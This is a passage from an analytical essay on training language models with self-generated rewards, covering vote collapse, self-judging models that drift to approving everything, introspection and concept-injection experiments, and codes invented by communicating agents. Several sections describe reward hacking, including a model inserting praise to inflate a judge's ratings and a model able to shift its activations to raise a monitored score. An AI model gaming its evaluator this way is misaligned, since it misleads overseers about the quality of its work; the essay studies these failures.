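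In one of the simpler cases, a problem has ten possible answers, each answer's reward is the probability that another sample would agree with it, and exploration pulls the model towards giving all ten the same probability. The boundaries for the strength of exploration are 0.10 and about 0.28. If the leading answer starts with a probability of 0.2 and the others share the rest equally, a strength of about 0.18 is enough to stop it from taking over. Once the leader has half the probability, only a strength above the upper boundary is enough, so a takeover is easiest to prevent early in training.

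Hwang and Hwang also prove that treating all answers alike during exploration never changes their ranking. If 12 starts ahead of 15, it stays ahead even if 15 is correct. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it can't put that answer first.

Their experiment with a language model fits this result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own votes for the MATH-500 problems and added a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 solutions was correct, but it lowered the chance that any one solution was correct. The extra correct answers are useful only to someone who has another way to recognise them.

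### What a collapsed model has as its target

An intrinsic reward can have definite content despite these failures. A majority vote, for example, has a clear rule that a solution can fail to meet. If seven solutions end in 12 and one ends in 15, the last one fails. A program that miscounted the votes would be wrong, and anyone with the eight solutions could find the error. The vote differs from the engineer's public screen in this respect. Training on it has a definite target, agreement among the model's answers, and a collapsed model hits that target almost every time. But the researchers meant agreement to stand for correctness, which a collapsed model no longer comes close to achieving.

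Before collapse, the two targets can be hard to tell apart, because agreement and correctness often go together, as headings and findings did in the summariser's training. On a selection account of content, we would ask which of the two explains why some habits survived training. The run with 32 wrong majorities helps answer this because it separated agreement from correctness, and training strengthened the common answers even though they were wrong. So when training strengthens a correct answer, it seems to do so because the answer is common, even while accuracy is rising.

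A model still needn't be trying to achieve its training target. The model trained on 32 wrong majorities became sure of its wrong answers and better at competition problems. An interpreter could reasonably describe it as a solver of mathematics problems with 32 firm misconceptions, and adding that it wanted to agree with itself would explain little more. A model that writes 12 in answer to everything may not be trying to do anything, including agree. We could test this by telling it that all its other attempts had ended in 15. If it wanted agreement, it should switch to 15, but if writing 12 were only a habit, it would probably keep writing 12. Either kind of model would have received a reward of 1 before the test, so we can't tell from the training record which kind it is.

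Agreement is also an undemanding target, because any set of answers satisfies it if the model gives that set consistently. Ten problems with two possible answers each have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Only one set is entirely correct, but a model that always gave the same set would receive the full reward for any of them. In Ding's experiment with the balance bonus, the Transformer settled on one way of sorting its inputs and hardly wavered from it. The correct rule and many others would have earned just as high a reward from the votes, so the votes can't explain why the network followed this one. According to Ding, the outcome depends on the answers the network favoured at the start, the parameters its problems share, and chance in the sampling.

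## Training models on their own verdicts

Rewards based on votes or confidence scores don't depend on comparing a model's answers with any stated criterion. Engineers can instead ask the model whether its answer meets a criterion, with a question such as "Does the response avoid the word 'travel'?", and turn its reply into the reward. Much like the summariser with its register, the model then trains on verdicts about its own work.

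*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) made this approach well known. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them for quality, and trains on preferences derived from those scores. The trained model then writes and scores the answers in the next round. Once the loop is running, it needs no new human ratings. According to *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026), models typically improve quickly in the early rounds and then plateau. Because it is hard to tell whether a score for general quality is right, some later experiments use requirements and puzzles that a program can also check.

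### When the judge softens

*Soft-SVeRL* trains Command R7B, a small language model, on 56,339 prompts whose instructions have several requirements, such as length limits and forbidden words. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, first turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight questions. A judge model answers yes or no to each question, and the reward depends on the share of yes answers. A program can check whether an answer really meets the requirements, and the researchers used one to measure progress on IFEval, a test with 541 prompts.

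In one run, Command R7B judged its own answers, and training updated the same parameters for answering and judging. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the reward rose. *Soft-SVeRL* calls this failure "always-yes collapse", because the judge eventually outputs "yes" to almost every question about almost every answer.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the share of answers that meet a requirement, *a* the chance that the judge approves an answer that meets it, and *b* the chance that it approves one that doesn't. Then

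average reward = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose half the answers meet the requirement (*p* = 0.5), and the judge approves 90% of the good answers (*a* = 0.9) and 30% of the bad ones (*b* = 0.3). The average reward is 0.60. If the model improves until three-quarters of its answers meet the requirement, the reward rises to 0.75. It also rises to 0.75 if the answers stay the same and the judge starts approving 60% of the bad ones. Both changes raise the reward equally, so maximising it does not favour better answers over a more lenient judge. If the judge approves everything, the reward is 1 even when no answer meets the requirement.

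*Soft-SVeRL* gives a second reason for the collapse. The answers a model is most likely to write may also be the ones it is most likely to overrate. A judge might therefore do well on a sample of answers written by others but badly on the answers it has to score in training.

The run counts as a failure because the verdict doesn't affect whether an answer contains the word "travel". The model's "yes" also became much less informative. At first, it was a fairly good sign that an answer met the requirement, but after training on its own yeses, the model would write "yes" about any answer.

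### Freezing the judge

One remedy is to stop training from changing the judge. The researchers tried this by using a frozen copy of the original Command R7B as the judge. This kept the standard fixed, but after 200 steps the trained model scored 73.83% on IFEval, almost exactly the same as before training.

The model scored much higher when trained with stronger judges. With the same checklists and number of steps, it reached 82.41% when the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a separate language model, and 84.00% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. It reached 87.20% when trained on the verdicts of the rule-checking program.

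GPT-OSS-20B was not a very accurate judge. In tests on individual requirements, it approved 87% of the answers that met them and 28% of those that didn't. Its verdicts were still useful because, if these two rates (*a* and *b*) stay fixed, the average reward is *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*, where *p* is the share of answers that meet the requirement. For this judge that is about 0.28 + 0.59*p*, which rises only if more answers meet the requirement. So a judge that makes many mistakes can still push training in the right direction, provided that its error rates stay the same as the answers change.

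### Correcting a judge that keeps changing

*Soft-SVeRL* also describes how one model can do both jobs. The model judges each item several times, and an item passes only if at least 75% of the votes are yes, which means all three out of three or at least six out of eight.

The model also trains as a judge on "gold" examples, answers for which the researchers already have the correct verdicts. It earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. In some runs it also trains on judging its own recent answers, with labels taken from its own votes. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as unmet if 37.5% or fewer are. Items in between are left out.

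Finally, a penalty discourages leniency. When an answer fails at least one item on its checklist, training makes the model less likely to repeat the yes votes it gave that answer, including the correct ones. For example, an answer might have exactly three bullet points, as instructed, and fail only because it used the word "travel", but the penalty would still apply to the yes votes about the bullet points. This may be why a heavy penalty did worse than a light one.

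| Version | IFEval score after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 |
| Gold examples, three votes, heavy penalty | 74.77 |
| Gold examples, three votes, light penalty | 75.56 |
| Gold examples and recent answers, three votes | 76.27 |
| Gold examples and recent answers, eight votes | 77.02 |

These gains are small beside those from a separate judge. The run that collapsed also lasted 400 steps, so we don't know whether the corrected versions would hold up for as long. And since all four used gold examples, we can't tell how much those examples contributed by comparing them. There is still good reason to think they matter, because the votes, the labels on recent answers and the penalty all start from the model's own verdicts. Only the gold examples can correct a mistake that the model always approves, much as the editor does by repeatedly checking the summariser's phrase "all findings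 covered" against the reports.

### Familiar answers and flattering ones

A model may also judge its own work too kindly even if training has not made it more lenient. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) list "self-preference bias" as a known weakness of feedback from AI systems, citing a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues.

This bias is an obvious problem when a model compares its answers with somebody else's, but it may not distort self-training, where all the competing answers come from the same model. If the judge added 0.2 to the score of everything it had written, answers that deserved 0.5 and 0.7 would get 0.7 and 0.9, and the better one would still score higher. The bias would distort training only if it favoured some of the model's answers more than others, such as those most typical of its style. Training would then make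 the typical answers even more common, much as sharpening does.

An answer can also influence the judge directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. During training, a judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality and consistency. The model learned to insert remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The remarks earned higher ratings without making the predictions more accurate. In the earlier arithmetic, *b* can therefore rise even if the judge never changes, because the model finds bad answers that the judge rates highly.

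The team responded by adding a second reward for examples where a program could check the prediction. It put the judge's ratings and the program's verdicts on a scale that goes up to 25, then combined them in a ratio of nine to one. If it applied those weights to each example, the program's check alone would not have removed the incentive to flatter. Raising the average rating from 3 to 5 adds 10 points to the judge's score, or 9 after weighting, whereas failing the program's check subtracts only 2.5.

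Two other measures deal with the flattery more directly. The judge's instructions are to grade predictable content by exact match, so praise inserted there gets no credit. The system also passes only the predicted output to the judge, so any praise in the model's reasoning doesn't reach it.

### A judge with the sum in front of it

He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 6 and 25 can reach 49 with 25 + 4 × 6. A solution may take many attempts to find but only a line of arithmetic to check. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 puzzles and kept another 1,000 for testing.

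The judging prompt gives the model its own expression, the available numbers and the target, but no solution to compare the expression with. The model has to check that the expression is valid, uses each number exactly once and equals the target, then answer True or False. For example, answering True to 25 + 6 + 4 is a mistake if the target is not 35.

He and colleagues do not make it entirely clear what the model's reward was. They mention a program that scores expressions "for reward score computation", which might suggest that the program's verdicts were part of the reward. But they also call the model's own verdict the proxy reward used in training, and they compare self-verification with a separate run that used the program's verdicts. Most likely, the program only measured how well training was going in the self-verification run. Their account of the test also leaves unclear whether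 the judge was the current model or a frozen copy, which couldn't have become more lenient.

Training on self-verification produced higher accuracy on the test puzzles than training on average log-probability. Reward accuracy, measured here against the program's verdicts, dropped around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the model trying to exploit the judge. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5.

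That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with the program half the time. A judge that always answered True would agree with it whenever the expression was correct. If the model solved 60% of its puzzles, that judge's reward accuracy would be 0.6, and it would rise as the model improved.

The better evidence is that the share of correct expressions, as measured by the program, kept rising. The training method reinforces an expression for scoring higher than the model's other attempts at the same puzzle. If every attempt had received a True, the verdicts would not have changed the model any further, so they must have kept separating some good attempts from bad ones.

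The wording of the judging prompt mattered too. The smaller base model learned only with the more detailed of two prompts, which told it to act as a strict verifier and not to look for its own solution. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, starting above 60% accuracy and passing 80%. All of these judges had the same access to the arithmetic, but it could help only if their verdicts depended on it.

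### Is this an external reward?

He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward and the majority vote as an intrinsic one. They argue that external checks stay reliable as models improve, since "a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves". That is true of compilers and would be true of a program that evaluated Countdown expressions. In this experiment, however, the reward came from the model's reply to a prompt, and a compiler would not have produced the dip at step 200.

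The classification does not distinguish what makes a verdict correct from what produces it. In Countdown, whether an expression equals 49 is a matter of arithmetic, which the model cannot influence. The model produces the verdict, which can be wrong and may change with training. So the model assesses its own answers, but the standard of correctness lies outside it. A majority vote differs because it is not a claim about the problem.

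Calling the reward external can wrongly suggest that it will stay reliable however long training goes on. In *Soft-SVeRL*, the requirements were as independent of the model as the sums in Countdown, but the unaided judge still collapsed.

### Checking the verifier

A mathematical proof is harder to judge than a Countdown expression, because a correct final line doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and verifies proofs. The verifier first learns from proofs that human experts have graded. Training then alternates between improving the verifier and using it to help train the proof writer, which is also rewarded for finding and repairing faults in its own drafts.

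A verifier could give the right grade for the wrong reason. It might mark down a flawed proof because "step 4 divides by zero" when the real flaw is in step 7. Meta-verification checks whether the faults the verifier reports are really in the proof. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2*, this substantially reduces the number of invented faults.

In the later stages, the system labels harder proofs without human help by spending more computation on verification, then trains the verifier further on those labels. Repeated attempts can catch an occasional oversight, but if the model can't recognise a certain kind of gap, every attempt will miss it, and training on the resulting label will teach the verifier to accept it. Meta-verification protects less against this than against invented faults, because it examines only faults that have been reported.

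The model performs strongly in competition mathematics, which suggests that its verdicts on proofs were reasonably accurate. This is a good result for self-assessment, but it does not show that the training loop could have started without the experts' grades.

### What the guarantees guarantee

Fu and colleagues present what they call the first rigorous theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training. In their mathematical model, however, nobody puts a criterion to the language model. The reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

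*r*(*y*) = log π(*y* | *x*),

the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives that answer. This makes it a reward for confidence, like those in the experiments on intrinsic reward.

Here, a model succeeds on a prompt if it gives its own most likely answer a probability above 1 − δ, whether or not that answer is correct. With δ at 0.5, a model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia with probability 0.99 has succeeded.

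The theorem makes three main assumptions. The class of models under consideration must contain the one that best meets the training objective. The likeliest answer must have a probability of at least *c* for every prompt in every round, where *c* is more than zero. It must also lead the runner-up by at least γ in log-probability. After *T* rounds with *n* pairs of answers in each, the share of prompts on which the model fails is then, with high probability, no more than about

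(1 / γδ√*n*) × [1/√*c* + √κ₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T*−1)/2)],

leaving out logarithmic factors. The quantity κ₀ describes how unsure the model was at the start. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the likeliest answer, so it would be 100 if that probability were 0.01 for every prompt.

Fu and colleagues emphasise that the last term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. But the definition of *c* covers every round, including the start, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*, and the last term cannot exceed the term before it. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound.

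For example, suppose the most likely answer to each prompt starts with a probability of 0.01 and never falls below that. Then κ₀ is 100 and *c* is 0.01. With γ = 1, δ = 0.5 and *n* = 10,000, the formula gives 0.4 after one round and approaches 0.2 as the rounds continue. This limit still depends on the model's initial uncertainty.

The theorem would apply to a criterion with no independent truth, but only because neither its assumptions nor its bound refers to a correct answer. It concerns how sure the model becomes of its favourite answer, whether that answer is right, wrong, or given to a question with no right answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are not aimed at "fitting an external true preference", and no later part of the theorem introduces one. So their result gives us no reason to expect good summaries from an agent whose own score defines success.

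### Which runs held

The training runs differed in whether the judge could change and in where corrections came from.

| Run | Did training change the judge? | Outside correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Soft-SVeRL*, model judges itself | Yes | None | Fell far below its starting score |
| *Soft-SVeRL*, frozen original | No | None | No gain |
| *Soft-SVeRL*, corrected judge | Yes | Gold examples | Small gain over 100 steps |
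| *Soft-SVeRL*, GPT-OSS judges | No | Verdicts of a stronger model | Large gain |
| He and colleagues, Countdown | Unclear | None | Gain, but the base model needed the detailed prompt |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Yes, in alternating stages | Experts' grades at first | Strong results |

In every run, the model's verdicts could be wrong about some fact, such as the value of a sum or whether a forbidden word was present. Without such a fact, nobody could have told which runs failed. But the run that collapsed had one too, so having one isn't enough to prevent collapse.

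The judge must also be able to detect the fact. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a reward that depended on whether a prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment. Training made almost no progress, partly because some predictions were identical to the real output, so the judge couldn't tell from the words where each text had come from.

Keeping the judge out of the update prevents it from becoming more lenient. The best evidence is from *Soft-SVeRL*, where the run that updated the judge collapsed, while the run with a frozen copy was steady, though useless. The corrected judge and *DeepSeekMath-V2* suggest that this separation isn't necessary when something else keeps the verdicts accurate. In Countdown, the task itself may have kept them accurate, since the judge could redo the sum each time.

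Outside correction can fix mistakes that freezing the judge would preserve. If the summariser's judge responded to headings instead of findings, a frozen copy would too. An editor could label a summary that missed a finding that had no heading, and training on that label could move the judge towards findings. But one example might only teach it to make an exception for that report.

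## Experiments on self-reports and on codes that only machines use

An editor can compare the 1 that the summariser gives itself with the report, but she has nothing similar to compare with its statement "I was trying to cover the findings". Since 2025, researchers have avoided this problem by establishing the right answer before they ask the question. They put a state into a model, measure one, or train the model to have a certain preference, and then check whether what the model writes about itself is true.

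### Injecting a concept

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long vector of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) obtained a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he added the bread vector to its activations as it answered, and on others he added nothing.

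To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and it had to name the concept. The order matters because a model pushed towards a word may write it, notice that it looks out of place, and infer the injection from the text, as any reader could. After one injection, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer.

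With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so its positive reports were informative even though it missed most injections. In one odd failure, the model denied detecting a thought after an injection of "ocean", but added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections made it ramble about the concept or write garbled text.

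To test whether the vectors simply pushed the model towards saying yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It didn't say yes any more often. Another test checked whether the model said yes because that let it talk about bread. The prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and its detection rate was still 18%.

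One of Lindsey's requirements, which he calls "grounding", is that a report must change when the state it describes changes. This relation is weaker than the grounding at issue for goals. A thermometer reading is grounded in Lindsey's sense because it depends on the room's temperature, but it doesn't cause that temperature.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on models with public weights, mainly Google's Gemma 3. Before its chat training, the model reported an injection about as often in trials without one (42%) as in trials with one (about 40%). In a second model, the ability to detect injections appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training on good answers alone. The paper traces detection to two groups of internal features. One group responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the other, which otherwise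 produces the answer "no".

The researchers also removed a direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals. Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The injections were the same, so part of the earlier failure seems to have come from what training had taught the model to say about itself. False alarms also depended on the wording of the prompt. The abstract of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives a false-alarm rate of zero across diverse prompts, but the rate was higher when the prompt only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, or asked it to write a story about an AI reporting its internal state.

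Noticing an injection and naming it are largely separate abilities. Unsurprisingly, a model with a bread vector in its late layers writes "bread". But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably say what. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A report of this kind could alert the summariser's engineers to something unusual about a summary without telling them that a finding was missing, whereas a report of a goal would have to identify the goal.

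### "Did you mean to say that?"

In an experiment on intentions, Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but he wrote the answer himself, choosing an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model replied that it was an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the vector after the inserted word didn't have this effect, and injecting the vector for a word unrelated to "bread" had a smaller effect.

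The model's answer therefore depended partly on a state that existed before the word appeared. This is a difficulty for the view that a model's verdict can settle what it intended. If the injected vector wasn't an intention, the model was wrong to say that it had meant the word. If the vector was an intention, the model was right about that but wrong that the intention had produced the word, because Lindsey typed it. Either way, the verdict was right or wrong about something it hadn't created.

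Crispin Wright could answer that his proposal applies only in good conditions, and that tampering with a model's activations violates them. That seems fair, but then the experiment can't support his proposal either, and we have no list of good conditions for a language model.

### Reading and moving a direction

A researcher can also measure a state that is already present in the model, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the activations separating two kinds of example. Suppose the activations consisted of two numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) best separated complete summaries from incomplete ones. Activations of (2, 1) would have a value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along that direction, and (1, −1) would have −0.2. If the model's output describes the second value as high, the researcher can show that the description is wrong without relying on the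 model's self-reports.

Researchers can check a model's report against a specific number from the probe, but they name that number based on the labelled examples. If every finding in the examples had its own heading, a probe labelled "findings covered" might be measuring headings. The model could then report the number perfectly, even if both the model and the researchers were wrong about what it measured.

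In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Ji-An and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They put example sentences in a model's prompt, each labelled by where the model's activations for that sentence fell along a chosen direction. The model learned to label new sentences and to shift its activations along that direction, without any change to its weights.

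Lindsey points out that the model could have done this without looking inward. If the sentences with high labels are mostly about the sea, a reader can give high labels to other sentences about the sea. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) therefore used a stricter design, meant to ensure that success required access to the model's own activations. It tested four models on three datasets and found significant control only in some settings. It concludes that the earlier results may have had superficial causes.

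*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) further separates the possible explanations. In each conversation, the model has to raise or lower a score that depends on its activations as it processes a sentence. It could do this by learning from the scores which sentences do well, by consulting its own activations to choose sentences, or by changing how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it. Having a different model write the sentences rules out the second explanation. The control that remains is limited, as the title indicates. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) directly altered a model's internal state and checked whether its reports changed too. They often did, which the paper treats as preliminary evidence of self-monitoring.

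It is easy to show that models have some control over their activations. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations moved towards the vector for that word. They moved less when he told the models not to think about it, but usually still stayed closer to the vector than normal. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling the models to think about it.

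This kind of control would be a drawback in an agent that scores itself. Engineers might replace the summariser's written score with a measurement of its activations along some direction, hoping that this would be harder to fake. But if the summariser could move its activations along that direction on request, it could raise its score while writing the same poor summary, much as Ring and Orseau's agents could raise their reward with the delusion box.

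### Preferences that training put there

Preferences are closer to goals than single concepts are. Lindsey describes a study by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-seeking when asked. The experimenters knew the right answer because they had chosen the training data.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Plunkett and colleagues, tested whether models could report numerically how much weight they gave each attribute in a decision. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose according to randomly generated weights, then estimated the weights behind each model's actual choices. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights that the models reported also correlated with the ones they were using, and further training on accurate reports made the reports more accurate.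 Reports from models without the first round of training were almost unrelated to the weights, so the fine-tuned models weren't just guessing what people usually care about.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar test, but measures faithfulness by comparing a model's report with the preferences its choices reveal, whether or not those are the preferences that training was meant to instil. If engineers trained the summariser to cover findings and it learned to mention headings, its report would be faithful if it named headings. The model gets no training on the reporting task, and each question has a separate context, so it can't work out the answer by rereading its earlier choices.

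A high correlation shows that the weights a model reports follow roughly the same pattern as the weights it uses, but the report can still mispredict individual choices. Suppose a model that chooses between flats gives a weight of 2 to space, 0 to light and −2 to distance from work, but reports weights of 4, 2 and 0. The correlation is perfect, because every reported weight is exactly 2 too high. If one of two otherwise identical flats has one more unit of light and is one unit further from work, it is worse by 2 under the weights the model uses but better by 2 under the weights it reports, so the report predicts the wrong choice.

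The preferences in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* also belong to named people for whom the model chooses. A model that reports them correctly may know how a character decides without wanting anything itself. Shanahan treats a simple agent's stated desire for self-preservation as role play, because the agent has no body or personal history that would amount to a self worth preserving. The reports in these experiments are tied to choices the model makes, but those choices may be part of the role too.

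### Is any special access needed?

In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan discussed a model that writes a sentence about elephants and then judges whether its "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. They were willing to call a correct answer a minimal kind of introspection, because the setting affects the sentence and the sentence affects the answer. But anybody could make the same judgement by reading the sentence. Lindsey would not count this case as introspection, since he requires the influence to run through the model's internal workings rather than its output.

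Binder and colleagues found a better candidate for special access. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and each model predicted itself better than other models trained to predict it. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. After allowing for similarity, they found no further advantage. According to Lindsey, models do have an advantage in modelling themselves, because the predictor and the model it predicts have the same learned abstractions, but these results don't show that models examine their own processing.

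The concept-injection results are harder to explain this way, because another reader couldn't detect an injected vector from the prompt. At least some reports therefore seem to depend on access to the model's internal states, though that access is unreliable and often lacks content.

Even if a model had good access to its internal states, that wouldn't make them private in principle. Each of these experiments works only because the researcher can find out what state the model is in without asking it. If nobody but the model could ever check the state it reported, the diarist's problem would arise again.

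### What an accurate report shows about a goal

Suppose the summariser passed every test. It writes "I score by the headings", a well-chosen probe gives the same result, its self-report changes when engineers alter its internal state, and its scores for new summaries fit what it wrote. This would be very useful because the engineers could learn about the problem before they came across a report in which a finding has no heading.

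But the summariser was scoring by the headings before anyone asked it. Engineers could delete its report, or train it to write "findings" instead, without changing its scores. Removing Gemma's refusals greatly changed what the model reported about the same injections, which suggests that this is a real possibility. So even a perfectly accurate report is only evidence of the goal.

A self-report can also help to set a goal. If the sentence "I cover the findings" stays in the summariser's prompt and guides its next summary, it works like a shopping list. But a false self-report could have the same effect. A summariser that had always followed the headings might write that it covers the findings, read that line before its next summary, and begin to look for findings. The sentence would then have helped to give it a new goal because it misdescribed the old one.

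### Two agents and seven signs

Models make these reports in human words, which had meanings before the experiment began. Other researchers have studied signs that start with no meaning. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of small neural networks on a game in which they had to invent a code.

Each agent has a private state, which is 0, 1 or 2, and sees it only at the start of a ten-step episode. It also has a context number that its partner doesn't need to know. At every step it sends one of seven signs, one of which is silence, and takes two actions, one depending on its own state and one on its partner's. The correct action for the partner's state is

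(partner's state + own context + time step) mod 3.

If the partner's state is 2, the agent's context is 4 and the time step is 3, the total is 9 and the correct action is 0. The agents share a reward that depends on both of them acting correctly, and in the main experiments each receives a small penalty whenever it isn't silent. The reward doesn't specify which sign should stand for which state.

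Agents chose the right action for their partner's state 91% of the time with messages and 33% of the time, which is chance, without them. The messages carried information mainly about the sender's own state, and after two rounds, probes of the receiver's memory could identify the partner's state almost perfectly.

Each of the ten pairs developed a different code, so a sign that meant 1 in one pair might mean 2 in another. Wu and Xiao tried all 90 ways of having an agent from one pair listen to an agent from another. On average, the foreign signs barely helped the listener, and in 51 of the 90 cases it did worse than it would have with no signs.

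The agents could also monitor themselves. After sending a sign, an agent received an echo of it, but a quarter of the time noise replaced the echo with a random sign. When the echo was wrong, the agent became more likely to speak at the next step. To find out what the agent was responding to, the researchers trained other agents with different kinds of feedback and then forced a mismatch.

| Feedback during training | Rise in the chance of speaking after a mismatch |
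|---|---|
| Echo of the agent's own sign | 23 percentage points |
| None | About 0 |
| The agent's sign from a different episode | About 0 |
| Both agents' signs, in random order and unlabelled | 24 percentage points |

The agents had evidently learned to compare the feedback with the sign they had just chosen, and could pick out their own sign without a label. A probe of an agent's memory always recovered the sign the agent had chosen, but recovered the sign that got through the noise only about 75% of the time. In a variant of the game, an agent's state sometimes changed after it sent a message. The agent then sent the sign for its new state instead of repeating the old sign.

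Wu and Xiao argue that their agents differ from a thermostat, whose set temperature comes from a person, because the agents judge an echo against a sign that they chose themselves, in a code that they developed. This is a good example of a standard that comes from an agent and that events can fail to match, because the agent chooses the sign before the echo arrives, as the shopper writes his list before he reaches the shop.

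However, the echo can show an agent only that its sign didn't get through, not that it chose the wrong sign. Suppose an agent is in state 2 and chooses the sign that its pair uses for state 1. If the channel is clear, the echo matches the choice and the agent finds nothing wrong. Its partner will still act on the wrong state, and both will lose reward.

### A partner's success as a criterion

In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) bases a reply to Wittgenstein on the partner's role. Two agents that develop a code people can't read appear to have a private language. Zhang argues that they nevertheless form a small community, and that the shared reward gives them a public criterion of correctness, because "miscommunication leads to negative reward".

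The paper's experiment puts two agents in opposite parts of a five-by-five grid with a treasure. Each sees its own position and the treasure, but not its partner. They receive 10 points when both are on the treasure and lose a point for every step. At each step they also exchange one of four symbols. In one condition they learn how to use the symbols, and in the other a fixed rule makes each symbol stand for the direction of the treasure. After training, the agents that learned their own code took 28.7 steps on average, and those with the fixed rule took 43.2.

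Zhang concludes that a code imposed from outside fits the agents' way of thinking less well. The result only weakly supports that conclusion, or any claim about what the symbols mean. As the task is described, the agents don't need to communicate, because each can see the treasure and can walk to it and wait, which takes at most eight steps from a corner. Both groups were much slower than that, and the experiment has no group without symbols for comparison. The agents also lose a point per step whether or not a message went wrong.

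Some of the figures don't fit together either. The paper gives the information in the learned code as 2.6 bits per symbol, but four symbols can carry at most 2. It also describes the learned code as needing 50.5% fewer steps, when 28.7 is about 34% fewer than 43.2. (The other group needed about 50% more.)

Wu and Xiao's game is a better test of the philosophical claim because the partner's success depends on the message, and a message can be wrong. If the sender is in state 2 but its sign leads the partner to act as if the sender were in state 1, the partner's action is incorrect regardless of what either agent computes about it.

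But the action is incorrect because of the game, which assigns the states and determines the right answer. Suppose the agents were instead rewarded whenever their guesses about a state agreed. A pair that always guessed 1 would then succeed every time, as a collapsed model does when it trains on its own votes. They would still be a community of two with a shared reward, but their sign for 1 would have nothing to do with anyone's state. A partner helps to supply a standard only if the partner's success depends on something besides the agents' agreement, as when Davidson's two speakers respond to the same table.

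The shared reward also measures the pair's success, not whether either agent uses a sign correctly. If both agents started using the sign for 1 to mean 2 and the sign for 2 to mean 1, they would do as well as before, and we would say the code had changed. If only the sender made the switch, both would lose reward, but the loss wouldn't show whether the sender was misusing the old code or the receiver had failed to learn a new one. We would blame the sender because we know how the pair used the signs before.

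Success also doesn't determine exactly what a sign means. The partner would do the same thing whether the sign meant "my state is 2" or "act as if my state were 2". Wu and Xiao tested the agents with context numbers that had never come up in training. The signs still tracked the sender's state, and the receivers still took in that state, but the agents' actions were close to chance. The rewards from training don't determine whether taking in the state without being able to use it counts as understanding the sign.

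These codes are not private in Wittgenstein's sense, because the experimenters know every state, can intercept every sign, and worked out what the signs tracked. In Zhang's experiment, a simple classifier could identify an agent's situation from its symbols 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though Zhang describes the code as having no recoverable translation.

### Does anyone have to be listening?

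Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that signals between machines do not count as communication until a person takes them up. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, he treats an assertion as a commitment that other people can challenge and that the speaker may have to justify or withdraw. In his view, language models make no commitments, so only the people who receive their output can hold it to a standard. He compares an exchange that nobody reads to signal processing, though it may have effects. He regards the conventions that groups of models settle on as stable patterns that become norms only when people assess them.

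He takes the same view of introspection experiments. They show that a model's reports depend on its internal states. He accepts this but denies that it makes the reports commitments. His test concerns a speaker's position in a practice, and he acknowledges that no evidence about behaviour could satisfy it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

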